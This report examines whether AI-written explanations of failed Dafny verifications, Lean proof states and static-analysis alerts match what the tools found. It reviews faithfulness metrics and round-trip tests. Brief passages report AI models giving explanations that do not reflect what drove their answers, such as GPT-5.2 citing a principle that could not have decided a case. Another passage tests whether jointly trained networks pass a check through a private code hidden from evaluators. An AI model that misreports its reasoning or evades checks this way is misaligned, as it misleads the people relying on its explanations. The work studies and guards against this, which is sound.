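# Do AI-written explanations of failed verifications, stuck proofs and static-analysis alerts match what the tools found?

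## What do a counterexample, a proof state and a static-analysis alert say?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a program or circuit meets its specification. Static analysis is a lighter method that examines source code without running it and looks for particular kinds of error, such as reading past the end of an array. Both rely mostly on software tools, which print a report when a check fails. Depending on the tool, the report is a set of values that breaks a stated property, a list of statements that still lack a proof, or a one-line warning. Few programmers find these reports easy to read, so they increasingly ask language models to explain them in plain language.

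Whether an explanation is right depends first on what the tool found. The *artifact* is the tool output being explained. Some artifacts show that a program is wrong, while others show only that the tool stopped before it reached an answer. The two can look almost the same on screen.

A one-line method is enough to see the difference. Here it is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

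```
method Pred(x: int) returns (y: int)
  requires 0 <= x
  ensures 0 <= y
{
  y := x - 1;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which every caller must satisfy. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which must hold when the method returns. Together they form the method's contract. Dafny rejects this method and gives the counterexample x = 0, y = −1.

### Counterexamples

Le Goues, Leino and Moskal (2011), in *The Boogie Verification Debugger*, describe the steps from code to counterexample. Dafny translates the program into the intermediate language Boogie. The Boogie tool turns the result into a verification condition, a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the code meets its contract, and passes the formula to an automatic solver such as Z3.

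The solver gets the question upside down. Verifiers of this kind negate the conclusion and ask whether any values satisfy what results, as Becker, Lourenço and Marché (2021), in *Explaining Counterexamples with Giant-Step Assertion Checking*, explain. For the method above, the query is

0 ≤ x ∧ y = x − 1 ∧ ¬(0 ≤ y)

If the solver returns "unsat", no such values exist and the contract holds. Here it returns "sat" with a model, which is an assignment of values to the variables. A reader can check by hand, without trusting the solver, that this model violates the contract: 0 meets the precondition, but 0 − 1 is −1, which is below 0.

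The counterexample is equally compatible with several repairs. The programmer could require 1 ≤ x from callers, weaken the postcondition to −1 ≤ y, or change the subtraction. A statement about why the failure happened (say, that the programmer forgot about zero) is a *diagnosis*, and it goes beyond what the artifact shows.

The solver can also return a third result, "unknown", when its methods can't handle the formula or the search runs out of time or memory. It may still return a model in that case, but the model's values are not guaranteed to violate the property being checked.

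Method calls and loops complicate counterexamples because verifiers like Dafny check each method separately. At a call, the verifier assumes only what the called method's postcondition states about the result. Becker and colleagues give a toy program in which one procedure sets x to n + 1, but its postcondition states only that x > n. A second procedure calls it with n = 2 and asserts that x = 3. The assertion holds whenever the program runs, but verification fails, and the solver typically returns x = 4 because the postcondition allows any x greater than 2. These values refute the formula, but the program is correct, and verification fails because the first procedure's postcondition is too weak to prove the assertion.

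To tell such cases apart, Becker and colleagues replay each counterexample in Why3, another verification platform. The first replay runs the program normally, and if the assertion fails at the reported place, the code violates it. If it does not fail, a second replay skips over every call and loop and takes their results from the counterexample. A failure that appears only in this second replay points to a weak contract or a weak loop invariant (a condition that must hold on every pass through a loop). If a replay gets stuck, the counterexample is invalid. On a suite of 24 programs with 247 checks, the method could classify 93 counterexamples, of which 57 showed real violations, 22 showed either a violation or a weak contract, and 14 were wrong. About one in seven of the classified counterexamples was therefore wrong, but the share could be much higher or lower if the 154 unclassified ones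 were included.

A model checker applies the same idea to systems that change step by step, such as circuits and communication protocols. It searches the states that the system can reach for one that breaks the property. Its counterexample is a *trace*, a run from the starting state to the bad one. Suppose a circuit starts a signed register x at 3 and subtracts 1 every clock cycle, and x must never fall below 0. The trace is 3, 2, 1, 0, −1. Another program can replay it on the design, which makes the trace a *certificate*, or machine-checkable evidence for the verdict. When a property holds, some model checkers output a different kind of certificate, an inductive invariant. This is a condition that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that is false in every bad state.

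### Proof states

Lean is a proof assistant that checks proofs written by the user. Most proofs consist of tactics, commands that solve a goal or break it into simpler ones. The tactics build a complete formal proof, which Lean's kernel then checks. Because of this check, according to the Lean Language Reference, a bug in a tactic can at worst cause a confusing error message, never an incorrect proof.

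While a proof is unfinished, Lean displays the *proof state*. Each goal in it has a list of assumptions and a conclusion, as the Lean Language Reference's *Reading Proof States* sets out. For the subtraction example the state is:

```
x : Int
h : 0 ≤ x
⊢ 0 ≤ x - 1
```

The letter h names the assumption that x is not negative, and the sign ⊢ marks the statement that still needs a proof. This is the same failure that Dafny reported, but without a failing value, so the reader has to work out that the goal is false when x = 0. If the assumption were 1 ≤ x, the rest of the display would look the same, but one tactic would finish the proof. The goal would also be true if the first line declared x as a natural number (`Nat`) instead of an integer, because Lean would then evaluate 0 − 1 as 0.

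A proof state therefore records where the proof stands. By itself it is no evidence for or against the goal.

### "False" and "not proved"

The error message that comes with a proof state usually adds less information than it seems to. For example, `linarith` is a widely used tactic for linear arithmetic in Lean. According to the documentation of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, it assumes the opposite of the goal and looks for a weighted sum of the available inequalities that gives a contradiction. It correctly fails on 0 ≤ x − 1, which is false for some integers, but it also fails on 0 ≤ x·x, which is true for all of them. This is because it treats x·x as one more unknown, and none of the available assumptions establish that this unknown is nonnegative. A variant called `nlinarith` first adds the missing fact that squares are not negative.

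Both the false goal and the true one produce the message that linarith "failed to find a contradiction". A thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2021), the record of Lean's public forum, shows the same message for another provable goal. A definition hid the inequality that linarith needed, and the advice in the thread was to unfold the definition.

Some solvers print output that is even easier to misread. Lean's `grind` tactic includes a solver for linear integer arithmetic, and the Lean Language Reference's *Linear Integer Arithmetic* gives an example in which it fails on the true goal x·x ≥ 0 and lists the assignment x := 0, x² := −1. This looks just like Dafny's x = 0, y = −1, but the assignment is impossible because 0² is not −1. The solver allows it because it treats x² as a variable unrelated to x. Under the default settings, the solver's method is complete for purely linear goals like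 the one about x − 1, and such an assignment is a real counterexample. A speed option makes the solver accept fractions, and it can then fail on a true statement about integers and list x := 62/117.

The wording of an error message can also be too strong. In a 2024 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Kyle Miller called the error message of another arithmetic tactic, `omega`, "a bit strong". The message contained the phrase "it is false", which was correct for the problem `omega` had constructed from the surrounding facts.

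Dafny users meet the same ambiguity. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users between September 2024 and March 2025, and one of them gave a small example. A method multiplies a non-negative number by a percentage between 0 and 100 and must return a result that is not negative. The result is never negative, but Dafny reports that "a postcondition could not be proved on this return path", because the solver did not establish that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. An inexperienced user guessed that the problem was the value of the percentage and added an assertion about it, which did not supply the missing fact. Adding one line that stated the rule about products made the proof succeed.

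A verifier may report "could not prove" because the program is wrong, because a correct program's contract or loop invariant is too weak, or because the solver fails on a correct and well-annotated program. Christakis, Leino and colleagues report in *Integrated Environment for Diagnosing Verification Errors* that when the executable code is correct, the usual cause of a warning is a missing annotation, and the theoretical limits of solvers matter less. They also found that programmers used to such warnings sometimes disbelieve a genuine one and keep trying to get a different result from the verifier, overlooking an obvious bug.

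### Alerts

A static analyser such as Eva, part of the Frama-C platform for C programs, needs no contract. For each variable, it computes a set that includes every value the variable can take in a real run, and possibly other values. Suppose the method goes on to read the array element a[x − 1], and the analyser's set for x runs from 0 to 9. The set for the index then runs from −1 to 8. Since −1 is not a valid index, the analyser raises an *alert* that the access may be out of bounds.

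If every caller passes an x of at least 1, and the array is long enough, no run can trigger the error and the alert is a *false alarm*. The alert doesn't show whether this is the case, because it has no failing values to substitute and no trace to replay. A typical alert in the Frama-C manual gives a file name and line number, the message "accessing out of bounds index", and the condition that the analyser could not establish, i < 10. In the manual's example, the error is real.

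Eva raises false alarms, but because its sets never leave out a real value, it is guaranteed to report every run-time error of the kinds it looks for. Many everyday analysers give up that guarantee to raise fewer alerts, so the absence of an alert from them is weaker evidence that the code has no such errors.

Much of an alert's meaning can depend on a single auxiliary verb. Qt's rule page for *FaultDetection-OutOfBounds* lists separate messages for an array access that "is out of bounds" and one that "might be out of bounds". An explanation that replaces "might be" with "is" changes the finding, even if it describes the line of code accurately.

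### Why the raw output is hard to read

The counterexample x = 0, y = −1 has been tidied, because a solver's own output uses internal variables in place of the program's. Le Goues and colleagues use a short Dafny method that inserts a node `n` into a linked list after a node `hd`. The method fails verification because nothing prevents a caller from passing the same node twice. Dafny's error message names the postcondition and a line number but does not mention that possibility. Z3's model contains this information, but in entries such as `*37` for a value in memory and `MapType1Select -> *40 *41 *17 -> *56` for a lookup. Models of this kind have hundreds of elements, sometimes a few thousand. Raw output can be hard to read even for small programs. In Debian's *counterexample.transcript.expect*, a file of raw output from an old Dafny version, a failed postcondition in a method called `Abs`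 comes with a block of machine-readable data in which −1 appears as `((- 1))`.

Model checker output is hard to interpret because it is long. It usually contains the full run up to the error, and a trace of 100 cycles over 200 signals has 20,000 values, of which perhaps a handful matter. The point where the run ends is also often not where the fault is. In the countdown circuit, the trace stops when the register goes negative, but the fault may be in whatever should have stopped the count at 0.

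Christakis and colleagues give an example of an error reported away from its cause. A method `Main` squares an integer a, calls `Max` on a and a², and asserts that the larger of the two is a². Dafny reports "assertion violation" at the assertion in `Main`, but the bug is in `Max`, which returns the smaller number. Once the programmer corrects it, Dafny reports the same message at the same assertion, this time because the postcondition of `Max` guarantees only that the result is one of the two inputs. For this second failure, the solver gives a = 2, a² = 4 and a result of 2, which the corrected `Max` would never return for those inputs. An explanation of the first failure would therefore be wrong for the second.

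Lean's proof states show much more of the context, but they are hard to read in other ways. Lean puts a dagger on assumptions that the user cannot refer to by name, abbreviates long terms, and shows values not yet determined as codes like `?m.8`. Altair (2023), a learner posting on the Lean forum, had trouble predicting or understanding the display, and one reply pointed out that it is very sensitive to the cursor's position.

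Toolmakers have tried to close the gap without language models. The debugger by Le Goues and colleagues labels memory locations with expressions from the source code, such as `hd.next`. *Improving Counterexample Quality from Failed Program Verification* (2022) introduces a procedure that extracts a counterexample from the prover's model and then minimises it. Dafny has its own counterexample tool, available in its editor and on the command line, which rewrites the solver's model in Dafny syntax so that the user sees variables from the program. (Verus, a similar verifier for Rust, normally gives no counterexample to rewrite.)

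Better notation has not been enough to make people use counterexamples. Of the 14 Dafny users whom Mugnier and colleagues interviewed, only one reported working with them, and with mixed results. This participant said that some counterexamples arise because the solver has "insufficient visibility into the objects of the counterexample", and that telling those from genuine ones "requires experience". The sample is small and came through referrals and personal contacts, so it cannot show how common counterexample use is among Dafny users. But everyone in it had worked on a Dafny project of more than 500 lines, and novices are unlikely to find it easier to tell which counterexamples are genuine.

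All 14 instead inserted extra assertions into the program, reran the verifier and watched which ones failed, much as a programmer sets breakpoints. One recalled a point in a proof that needed 50 assertions. Two professors in the group said the difficulty arises because Dafny, unlike Lean, does not display the facts available to the solver at a given point, so users have to reconstruct them in their heads. A language model that receives only the program and Dafny's one-line message also has to reconstruct those facts.

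## When is an explanation of such a report faithful?

Suppose a programmer pastes the `Pred` method and Dafny's counterexample into a chatbot, which replies, "It fails because x may be negative; require x ≥ 0." This explanation doesn't match the counterexample, in which x = 0. The precondition already requires x ≥ 0, so if the programmer adds that line again, the method still fails at x = 0. The reply sounds reasonable anyway because negative inputs are a common source of bugs.

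### Four kinds of claim

The reply makes a claim about the cause and another about the repair. Explanations of tool reports usually also state what the report contains and what the result means. These claims can be wrong in different ways:

| Kind of claim | Example for `Pred` | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "The counterexample is x = 0, y = −1." | The artifact has a different value, name, line or step. |
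| Verdict | "The code violates its contract." | The tool established something weaker, for example only that it found no proof. |
| Diagnosis | "The precondition lets 0 through." | The named condition is absent, or the failure would remain without it. |
| Fix | "Require x ≥ 1." | The check still fails after the change, or passes only because the change gives up something the program should guarantee. |

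A reader can check a content claim from the artifact alone, but checking a verdict claim also requires some knowledge of the tool. In the toy program by Becker and colleagues, the solver returns x = 4, a value that no run produces. An explanation that reports this value is correct about the content, but it gets the verdict wrong if it adds that x can be 4 when the program runs.

Diagnoses are harder to check because they depend on the program, its contract and often the programmer's intention. For `Pred`, the counterexample does not show whether the precondition or the postcondition is at fault. The table's test for diagnoses is only a first approximation, since there are competing theories of what counts as a cause. Rerunning the verifier only partly checks a fix, because weakening the postcondition would also make `Pred` pass but would be a bad repair if callers rely on a nonnegative result.

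A diagnosis can even agree with every value in the artifact and still come with a wrong fix. If `Pred` had no precondition, Dafny could report x = −5, y = −6 as a valid counterexample, and the diagnosis "x may be negative" would match it. But requiring x ≥ 0 still allows x = 0, where the method fails. The condition that works is x ≥ 1. Comparing the chatbot's reply only with the counterexample would not reveal this error.

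An explanation is *faithful* if everything it claims about the artifact is true and it omits nothing that would change the reader's conclusion. Content and verdict claims are about the artifact, but a diagnosis or a fix goes beyond it, so a faithful explanation can still name the wrong cause.

Some researchers use "faithful" more broadly. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 explain eight counterexamples from four hardware designs. They called an explanation faithful only if it gave the right clock cycle, signals and failure mechanism, and made no unsupported claims about signals. With their first prompt, the model named the right signals in all eight cases and never invented one. It gave the right cycle in four cases and the right mechanism in five, but only three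 explanations met all four criteria. Eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a model can identify the right signals and still misdescribe how the failure happened.

### Claim precision and coverage

For content claims, we can quantify the comparison with the artifact. Let F(C) be the set of facts in the artifact C, and F(E) the set of facts that the explanation E asserts. The overlap F(C) ∩ F(E) contains the facts in both, and |S| is the number of members of a set S.

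claim precision = |F(C) ∩ F(E)| / |F(E)|

coverage = |F(C) ∩ F(E)| / |F(C)|

Claim precision falls when the explanation asserts something false, and coverage falls when it leaves something out.

The trace of the countdown circuit has five facts: x is 3 at the start, 2 after one cycle, 1 after two, 0 after three and −1 after four. Suppose an explanation reads "x starts at 3, is 2 after one cycle and 1 after two, and drops to −1 after three". Three of its four facts are in the trace, so its claim precision is 3/4 and its coverage is 3/5. The false fact suggests that the register skipped 0, so an engineer would look for a cycle in which the circuit subtracted 2. A shorter explanation, "x starts at 3 and is −1 after four cycles", has a coverage of only 2/5, but its claim precision is 1 and it would not mislead the engineer.

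Neither ratio measures whether diagnoses and fixes are correct, because the artifact lists no causes or repairs to compare them with. For example, an explanation might read "with x = 0 the method returns −1, which violates the postcondition, so require x ≥ 0". If the artifact's facts are the two values and the violated postcondition, claim precision and coverage are both 1, even though the advice is useless because x ≥ 0 still allows x = 0.

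Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, use these ratios and call them soundness and completeness. Each fact in their scheme pairs a value with its role, such as "second state of the path", so a correct name in the wrong place counts as false. Because facts are hard to extract from prose, they use a round-trip test, in which a second model rebuilds the certificate from the explanation and the rebuilt facts stand in for F(E). The second model also makes mistakes, and about 3.6% of correct reference explanations failed the test.

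### One false claim or an average

Their main measure is stricter than average claim precision because an explanation fails if it contains even one false claim. Suppose ten explanations make ten claims each, and ten of the hundred claims are false. Average claim precision is 90% wherever the errors fall. If each explanation contains one false claim, none passes the strict measure, but if all ten are in the same explanation, the other nine pass.

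Real results also tend to look much worse under the strict rule. Krishnamurthy's team scored eight explanations on four criteria each. The model passed 25 of the 32 checks (78%), but only 38% of its explanations met all four criteria. Rodriguez and colleagues trained a small network to explain certificates from financial compliance workflows. In its best single configuration, 61.7% of 420 explanations had no false facts, although average coverage was 0.94. With a better method of choosing among candidate explanations, 42 still failed, 33 of them because of a single incorrect fact.

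The strict rule better reflects the risk to someone acting on a single explanation, who doesn't know which claim is false. But it treats all false claims alike. In one example from the same work, a language model wrote "CounterPartyExposure" for "CounterpartyExposure", and the explanation failed because of that capital letter, with a score of 4/5. In another, the certificate recorded a failed proof by induction, with separate lists of states for the base case and the step case. The explanation put a base-case state in the step list, replacing the correct state. This error misstates the structure of the proof, yet the explanation scored 7/8, higher than the one with the harmless capital.

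In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for degrees of faithfulness rather than an all-or-nothing standard, because an explanation of a neural network only approximates the network's reasoning and will deviate from it somewhere. The argument is convincing for neural networks but applies poorly to tool reports. A counterexample has a finite list of values, and a sentence that repeats two of them correctly is true. Full coverage of a long trace may be unrealistic, but an explanation of any artifact can avoid false content claims.

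### When leaving something out misleads

If only five of the 20,000 values in a long trace matter, an explanation that gives just those five has a coverage of 0.025% but is far better than one that lists every value. Low coverage is therefore a fault only if a missing fact would change the reader's conclusion.

How much an explanation can safely omit depends on the type of certificate. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a path from a starting state to a target still shows that the target is reachable if the explanation skips some states in between. But an inductive invariant written as a list of states proves that the system never leaves the list, and this may no longer hold if the explanation omits a state. Some certificates fall in between, such as a run that ends in an endless loop and so never does what it should. The explanation can shorten the route to the loop but should describe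 the whole loop, because the loop is why the property fails.

The most dangerous omissions can be very short. One of their examples is a property that is "safe up to depth 11", meaning that the tool looked for violations only in runs of limited length. Without "up to depth 11", the reader would think the tool had proved the property for runs of any length. If the six states named in that example and the depth bound count as seven facts, an explanation that omits only the bound still has 6/7 coverage. An explanation also turns a qualified verdict into a false one when it drops "might" from an alert, or describes a solver's model without mentioning that the solver returned "unknown".

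Whether an omission misleads also depends on the reader, which makes this half of the definition harder to score than claim precision. Suppose an assertion after a method call fails, and the explanation says "the assertion fails with x = 4". An experienced Dafny user will suspect a weak contract, but a newcomer will probably look for the code that produces 4, which may not exist.

### Faithfulness to the model's own reasoning

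Most research on language models uses "faithful" in the sense of Jacovi and Goldberg, who define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. If a model rejects a loan application, for example, a faithful explanation gives the reasons that actually produced the rejection. This report uses the word differently, because a model that explains a Dafny counterexample is explaining the output of another program. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates "input faithfulness", agreement with what the user supplied, from "reasoning faithfulness", and finds that many researchers confuse them.

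Faithfulness to the tool's report and faithfulness to the model's reasoning call for different kinds of evidence. Anyone can open the counterexample and see whether x is 0, or replay a trace to see where it ends. A person who knows the tool can write a reference answer in advance, as the hardware study did. Nobody has a comparable record of a model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness to that reasoning, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

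Researchers typically test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) object in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests show only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, since different processes could still produce the answer and the explanation. When they ran several tests on the same models and data, the results disagreed.

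In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its answer to a slightly different case. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The score is the gain in accuracy from seeing the explanation, as a share of the largest possible gain. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 30%, because the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they decide. But about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

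GPT-5.2 gave one of these misleading explanations when it had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. The explanation was right that the numbers were equal, but the stated principle could not have decided the case.

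Conversely, an explanation can be faithful to the chatbot's reasoning but wrong about the artifact. This would happen if the chatbot overlooked the precondition of `Pred`, concluded that x could be negative, and reported exactly that. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that, for predictions in general, a wrong answer can come with a faithful account of the reasoning behind it.

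Some evidence suggests that correctness is a poor guide to this second kind of faithfulness. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 medical exam questions and asked them to name the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed in only 23.3% of cases, and less often when the original answer was correct (21%) than when it was wrong (40%). This comparison probably overstates the problem, because several symptoms in an easy question may point to the same diagnosis, and deleting one leaves enough evidence for the right answer even if the model used them all. Still, a correct answer does not guarantee that the stated reasons produced it.

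A programmer with a failed verification usually needs only the first kind of faithfulness. If an explanation of the counterexample is true and complete enough, it matters little whether the model worked through the subtraction or recognised a textbook exercise. How the model reached the explanation matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the model on unfamiliar programs.

### Plausibility and usefulness

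A *plausible explanation* reads as convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The chatbot's reply about negative numbers is plausible and false. True explanations can also sound implausible. When Lean's `grind` fails to prove x·x ≥ 0, anyone explaining the failure accurately has to report that the solver set x to 0 and x·x to −1, which looks like the explainer's mistake. Plausibility also depends on the reader's expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson even when a specialist can see that the reasoning is flawed.

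An explanation can be useful for reasons unrelated to its truth. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting does not reflect how the system reached its answer. Similarly, the advice to require x ≥ 0 in `Pred` might lead the programmer to look at the precondition, notice that it allows 0, and change the 0 to 1. If a study counted only successful repairs, it would score that explanation as a success.

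Faithful explanations can be useless too. A sentence-by-sentence translation of all 20,000 values in a trace would have perfect claim precision and coverage, but hardly anyone would read it to the end. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to measure whether explanations help people act. They want faithfulness measured as well, because they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The programmer who fixed `Pred` after bad advice was lucky, and another might have added the redundant line and concluded that the verifier was broken.

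## How accurately do models restate what a counterexample contains?

An explanation of a counterexample is useful only if it gets the values and steps right. In June 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at J.P. Morgan AI Research published a large test of this skill. The states in their compliance workflows have names such as `SanctionsScreening` and `CollateralCheck`.

### From certificate to English and back

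In their round-trip test, the second model sees only the explanation, and an ordinary program compares the certificate it rebuilds with the original.

One published example is a path from `KYCVerification` through `SanctionsScreening` and `CollateralCheck` to `SettlementFinal`. The explanation names the four states in that order. The second model rebuilds the path, and the program finds the same five facts in both versions: the position of each of the four states, and the target. If the explanation had swapped the two middle states, two of the five facts would have been wrong.

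The test set had 420 certificates of six types:

| Type | What it contains | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | A path to a target state | The system can get there. |
| Witness pair | A path | Two requirements can hold together. |
| Lasso | A path that leads into an endless loop | Something that should happen never does. |
| Bounded proof | A run or a set of checked states, with a depth limit | There is a violation within the limit, or there is none. |
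| Inductive invariant | A set of states | The system never leaves the set. |
| k-induction | A base set, a step set and a number k | The property holds for k steps, and any k good steps lead to another good one. |

Each type has a YES and a NO version, making 12 categories. The labels are confusing because YES on a bounded proof means the tool found a violation, while YES on an inductive invariant means the system is safe. A NO certificate may contain only a single starting state, as in the published example for reachability, or more information, such as the step that breaks a proposed invariant.

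An explanation passed if the rebuilt certificate contained no wrong facts, even if some facts were missing.

### Results for general models

The researchers tried GPT-4o, GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, which gives 16 pairings. The models saw a few worked examples and had one attempt at each certificate. The best pairing, with Opus 4.5 as both writer and reader, passed 76.1% of the time, and the worst passed 65.3%. The researchers' own small network reached 90.0%. The table compares it with the Opus pair:

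| Type | NO: Opus pair | NO: small network | YES: Opus pair | YES: small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 60% | 73% | 80% | 83% |
| Witness pair | 77% | 90% | 77% | 87% |
| Bounded proof | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Inductive invariant | 73% | 87% | 87% | 97% |
| Lasso | 77% | 93% | 80% | 97% |
| k-induction | 73% | 73% | 87% | 100% |

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the general models all tended simply to list the certificate's contents in prose. The models misspelled state names, left states out of long lists, and gave states the wrong role. The researchers don't report how often each kind of error occurred.

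The paper attributes the 43% to invented and misspelled names. Those errors can't fully explain it, because the same pair passed every YES bounded proof, and the published example of such a proof has an 11-step run with names just as long. A NO certificate, however, contains both a run and a separate set of checked states, so the reader may have had trouble telling which states belonged to which. The 60% on NO reachability is also odd if most of those certificates contain a single state, as the example does, though the paper's failure analysis describes them as having three or more sequences.

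The paper has other inconsistencies. It reports that the small network passed 29 of 35 cases for YES witness pairs and gives this as 87%, but it is 83%. All the percentages in the table above would fit 30 cases per category, and 274 passes out of 360 would give the overall 76.1%. The researchers also say the network has under a million parameters, although the layer sizes they list imply more than ten million. None of this would reverse the ranking, but they released neither code nor data, so nobody outside the bank can resolve the discrepancies.

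### Whose mistake is a failed round trip?

About 24% of the best pair's round trips failed, but this isn't the share of explanations that were wrong, because the second model can misread a correct one. The paper reports the rate of such misreadings only for the small network's reader (3.6%).

How often an explanation passes seems to depend partly on which model reads it. Explanations by Opus 4.5 passed 76.1% of the time when Opus also read them, but 69% to 73% of the time with the other three models. Since the writer is the same, the gap must come mostly from the reading. All four models did best when paired with themselves, and the researchers suspect that each has habits of phrasing that other models parse less well. A score from a matched pair may therefore overstate how clear the explanations would be to other readers, including people.

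A faulty explanation can also pass if the reader silently fixes a misspelled name or correctly guesses a missing target. Rodriguez and colleagues call their 90.0% a lower bound on the share of faithful explanations, but that holds only if such passes are rarer than misreadings.

Two networks trained together could also cheat by developing a private code that only the second network can decode. To test for this, the researchers altered the explanations before giving them to the second network, which clearly does use the words and their order. With one fixed setting, 61.7% of unaltered explanations passed. Shuffling the words cut this to 6.2%, and replacing all the content with random words cut it to zero. When two state names were swapped, 17.1% still passed, but some of these passes may be legitimate because the order of states in an inductive invariant doesn't matter.

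### How the small network reached 90%

The network's main advantage is that it can copy. At each word, it mixes two probability distributions:

P(w) = p · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p) · P_copy(w)

Here P_vocab covers the words in the network's vocabulary, P_copy covers the words in the certificate, and p is the weight given to P_vocab. The value of p was close to 0 for state names and close to 1 for the English around them. A copied name can't be misspelled, but it can end up in the wrong place. Of the network's 42 remaining failures, 20 were states in the wrong role and 14 were omissions that meant the rebuilt sequence didn't match the original. In the other eight, the English around the names was wrong, for example describing a loop as the path leading to it.

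The network's best score with a single setting was 61.7%, well below the Opus pair, so copying alone did not beat the general models. The researchers then tried 37 settings, which differed in the training checkpoint and in how the network searched for its next words. Choosing the best setting for each category raised the score to 78.6%. For the harder categories, they then ran all 37 settings on every certificate and kept the explanation whose round trip recovered the most facts, raising the total to 90.0%.

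This is a reasonable way to use the network, since the original certificate is available whenever somebody wants it explained, but it makes the comparison with models that had one attempt unfair. The Opus pair failed 24% of the time. If a second attempt failed equally often and independently of the first, and the program always picked a passing attempt when there was one, the pair would score 1 − 0.24², or about 94%. Real attempts at the same certificate tend to fail together, so the gain would be smaller, but it could easily close much of the gap.

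Rodriguez and colleagues argue that 37 attempts per certificate would be impractical with general models because they would take about six minutes and cost $0.74. That is an obstacle for a bank with 10,000 certificates a day, but 74 cents is cheap for a programmer stuck on one failed verification.

The selection also uses the same reader and comparison program as the final score, so it favours explanations that suit this reader. The network's sentences follow 48 templates, four for each category, which an ordinary program could also fill in. When the researchers withheld one template per category from training and tested on those templates, the score fell to 82.4%.

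### A restatement can pass and explain nothing

The program compares states, their roles, and numbers such as the depth limit, but not the verdict. An explanation of a broken invariant could list every state correctly, say that the system is safe, and still pass.

Explanations with omissions can also pass. In one published example, the explanation leaves a state out of the path leading to a loop and passes with a coverage of 7/8. That omission is harmless. But the program compares inductive invariants as unordered sets, so leaving a state out of an invariant also adds no wrong fact, even though the proof may depend on that state.

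Even a complete and correct restatement may tell the reader little. One reference explanation reports that the system can reach `RegulatoryCheck` from `RegulatoryReporting` and names the states in between, but it refers to the requirement only as "the property". A compliance officer would not learn which rule the tool checked, or whether reaching `RegulatoryCheck` is good or bad. The round trip tests content claims, and an explanation can pass it by listing names.

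Round trips that start from English have a similar gap. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applies one to legal rules. A model formalizes a rule, translates it back into English and formalizes it again, and a solver checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. About 16% of the rules that passed had still changed in meaning, according to a separate automatic check of whether one text follows from another. That check also makes mistakes, but two formal versions can agree with each other and both misstate the law.

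### Is a round trip better than asking directly?

A simpler method is to show one model both texts and ask whether they match. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on the related problem of checking whether a formal specification matches what its author asked for in English. Their benchmark has 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal specification, with the specifications written in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle or Rocq.

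In their version, Claude Haiku 4.5 translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the translation with the requirement. In one example, the required method removes the first element of an array, but the contract describes removing the last. Haiku translates the contract correctly, and Sonnet detects the mismatch.

Each score is the average of the share of matching pairs that the system accepted and the share of mismatched pairs that it rejected. The round trip scored 88% to 93%, depending on the language. A single call to Sonnet with both texts and the same background information scored 83% to 89%.

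When Haiku could see the requirement, the system caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the mismatches, presumably because the translation shifted towards what the specification was supposed to say. A programmer who pastes a contract into a chatbot together with its comments may run into the same problem.

The round trip's advantage depends on which model does the comparing. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored 92% to 96% when asked directly with the same background information, and a variant of the round trip changed this by less than a point. In an earlier comparison on model-written Lean statements, which Amster and colleagues mention, the round trip lost, 0.65 to 0.85, on F1, a score that penalizes both missed errors and false accusations. A second translation may therefore not be worthwhile for a strong model.

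### A model checker as the answer key

In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (August 2026), Gross and Spieker test explanations of automated decisions, such as why a robot turned left. Instead of a second model, they use Storm, a probabilistic model checker that computes exact probabilities for systems that involve chance. If a robot on a slippery grid moves in the intended direction 80% of the time, Storm can calculate its best possible chance of reaching the exit from every square.

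Those results serve as the answer key for ten kinds of question. Five concern a single state:

- How likely is success from here?
- Must every successful run pass through this state?
- Which action is best?
- Which action is worst?
- How do all the actions rank?

In two more, the model must decide whether a group of states contains such an unavoidable state, or a dead end from which success is impossible. In the last three, the model compares two states and picks the more promising one, the safer one or the unavoidable one.

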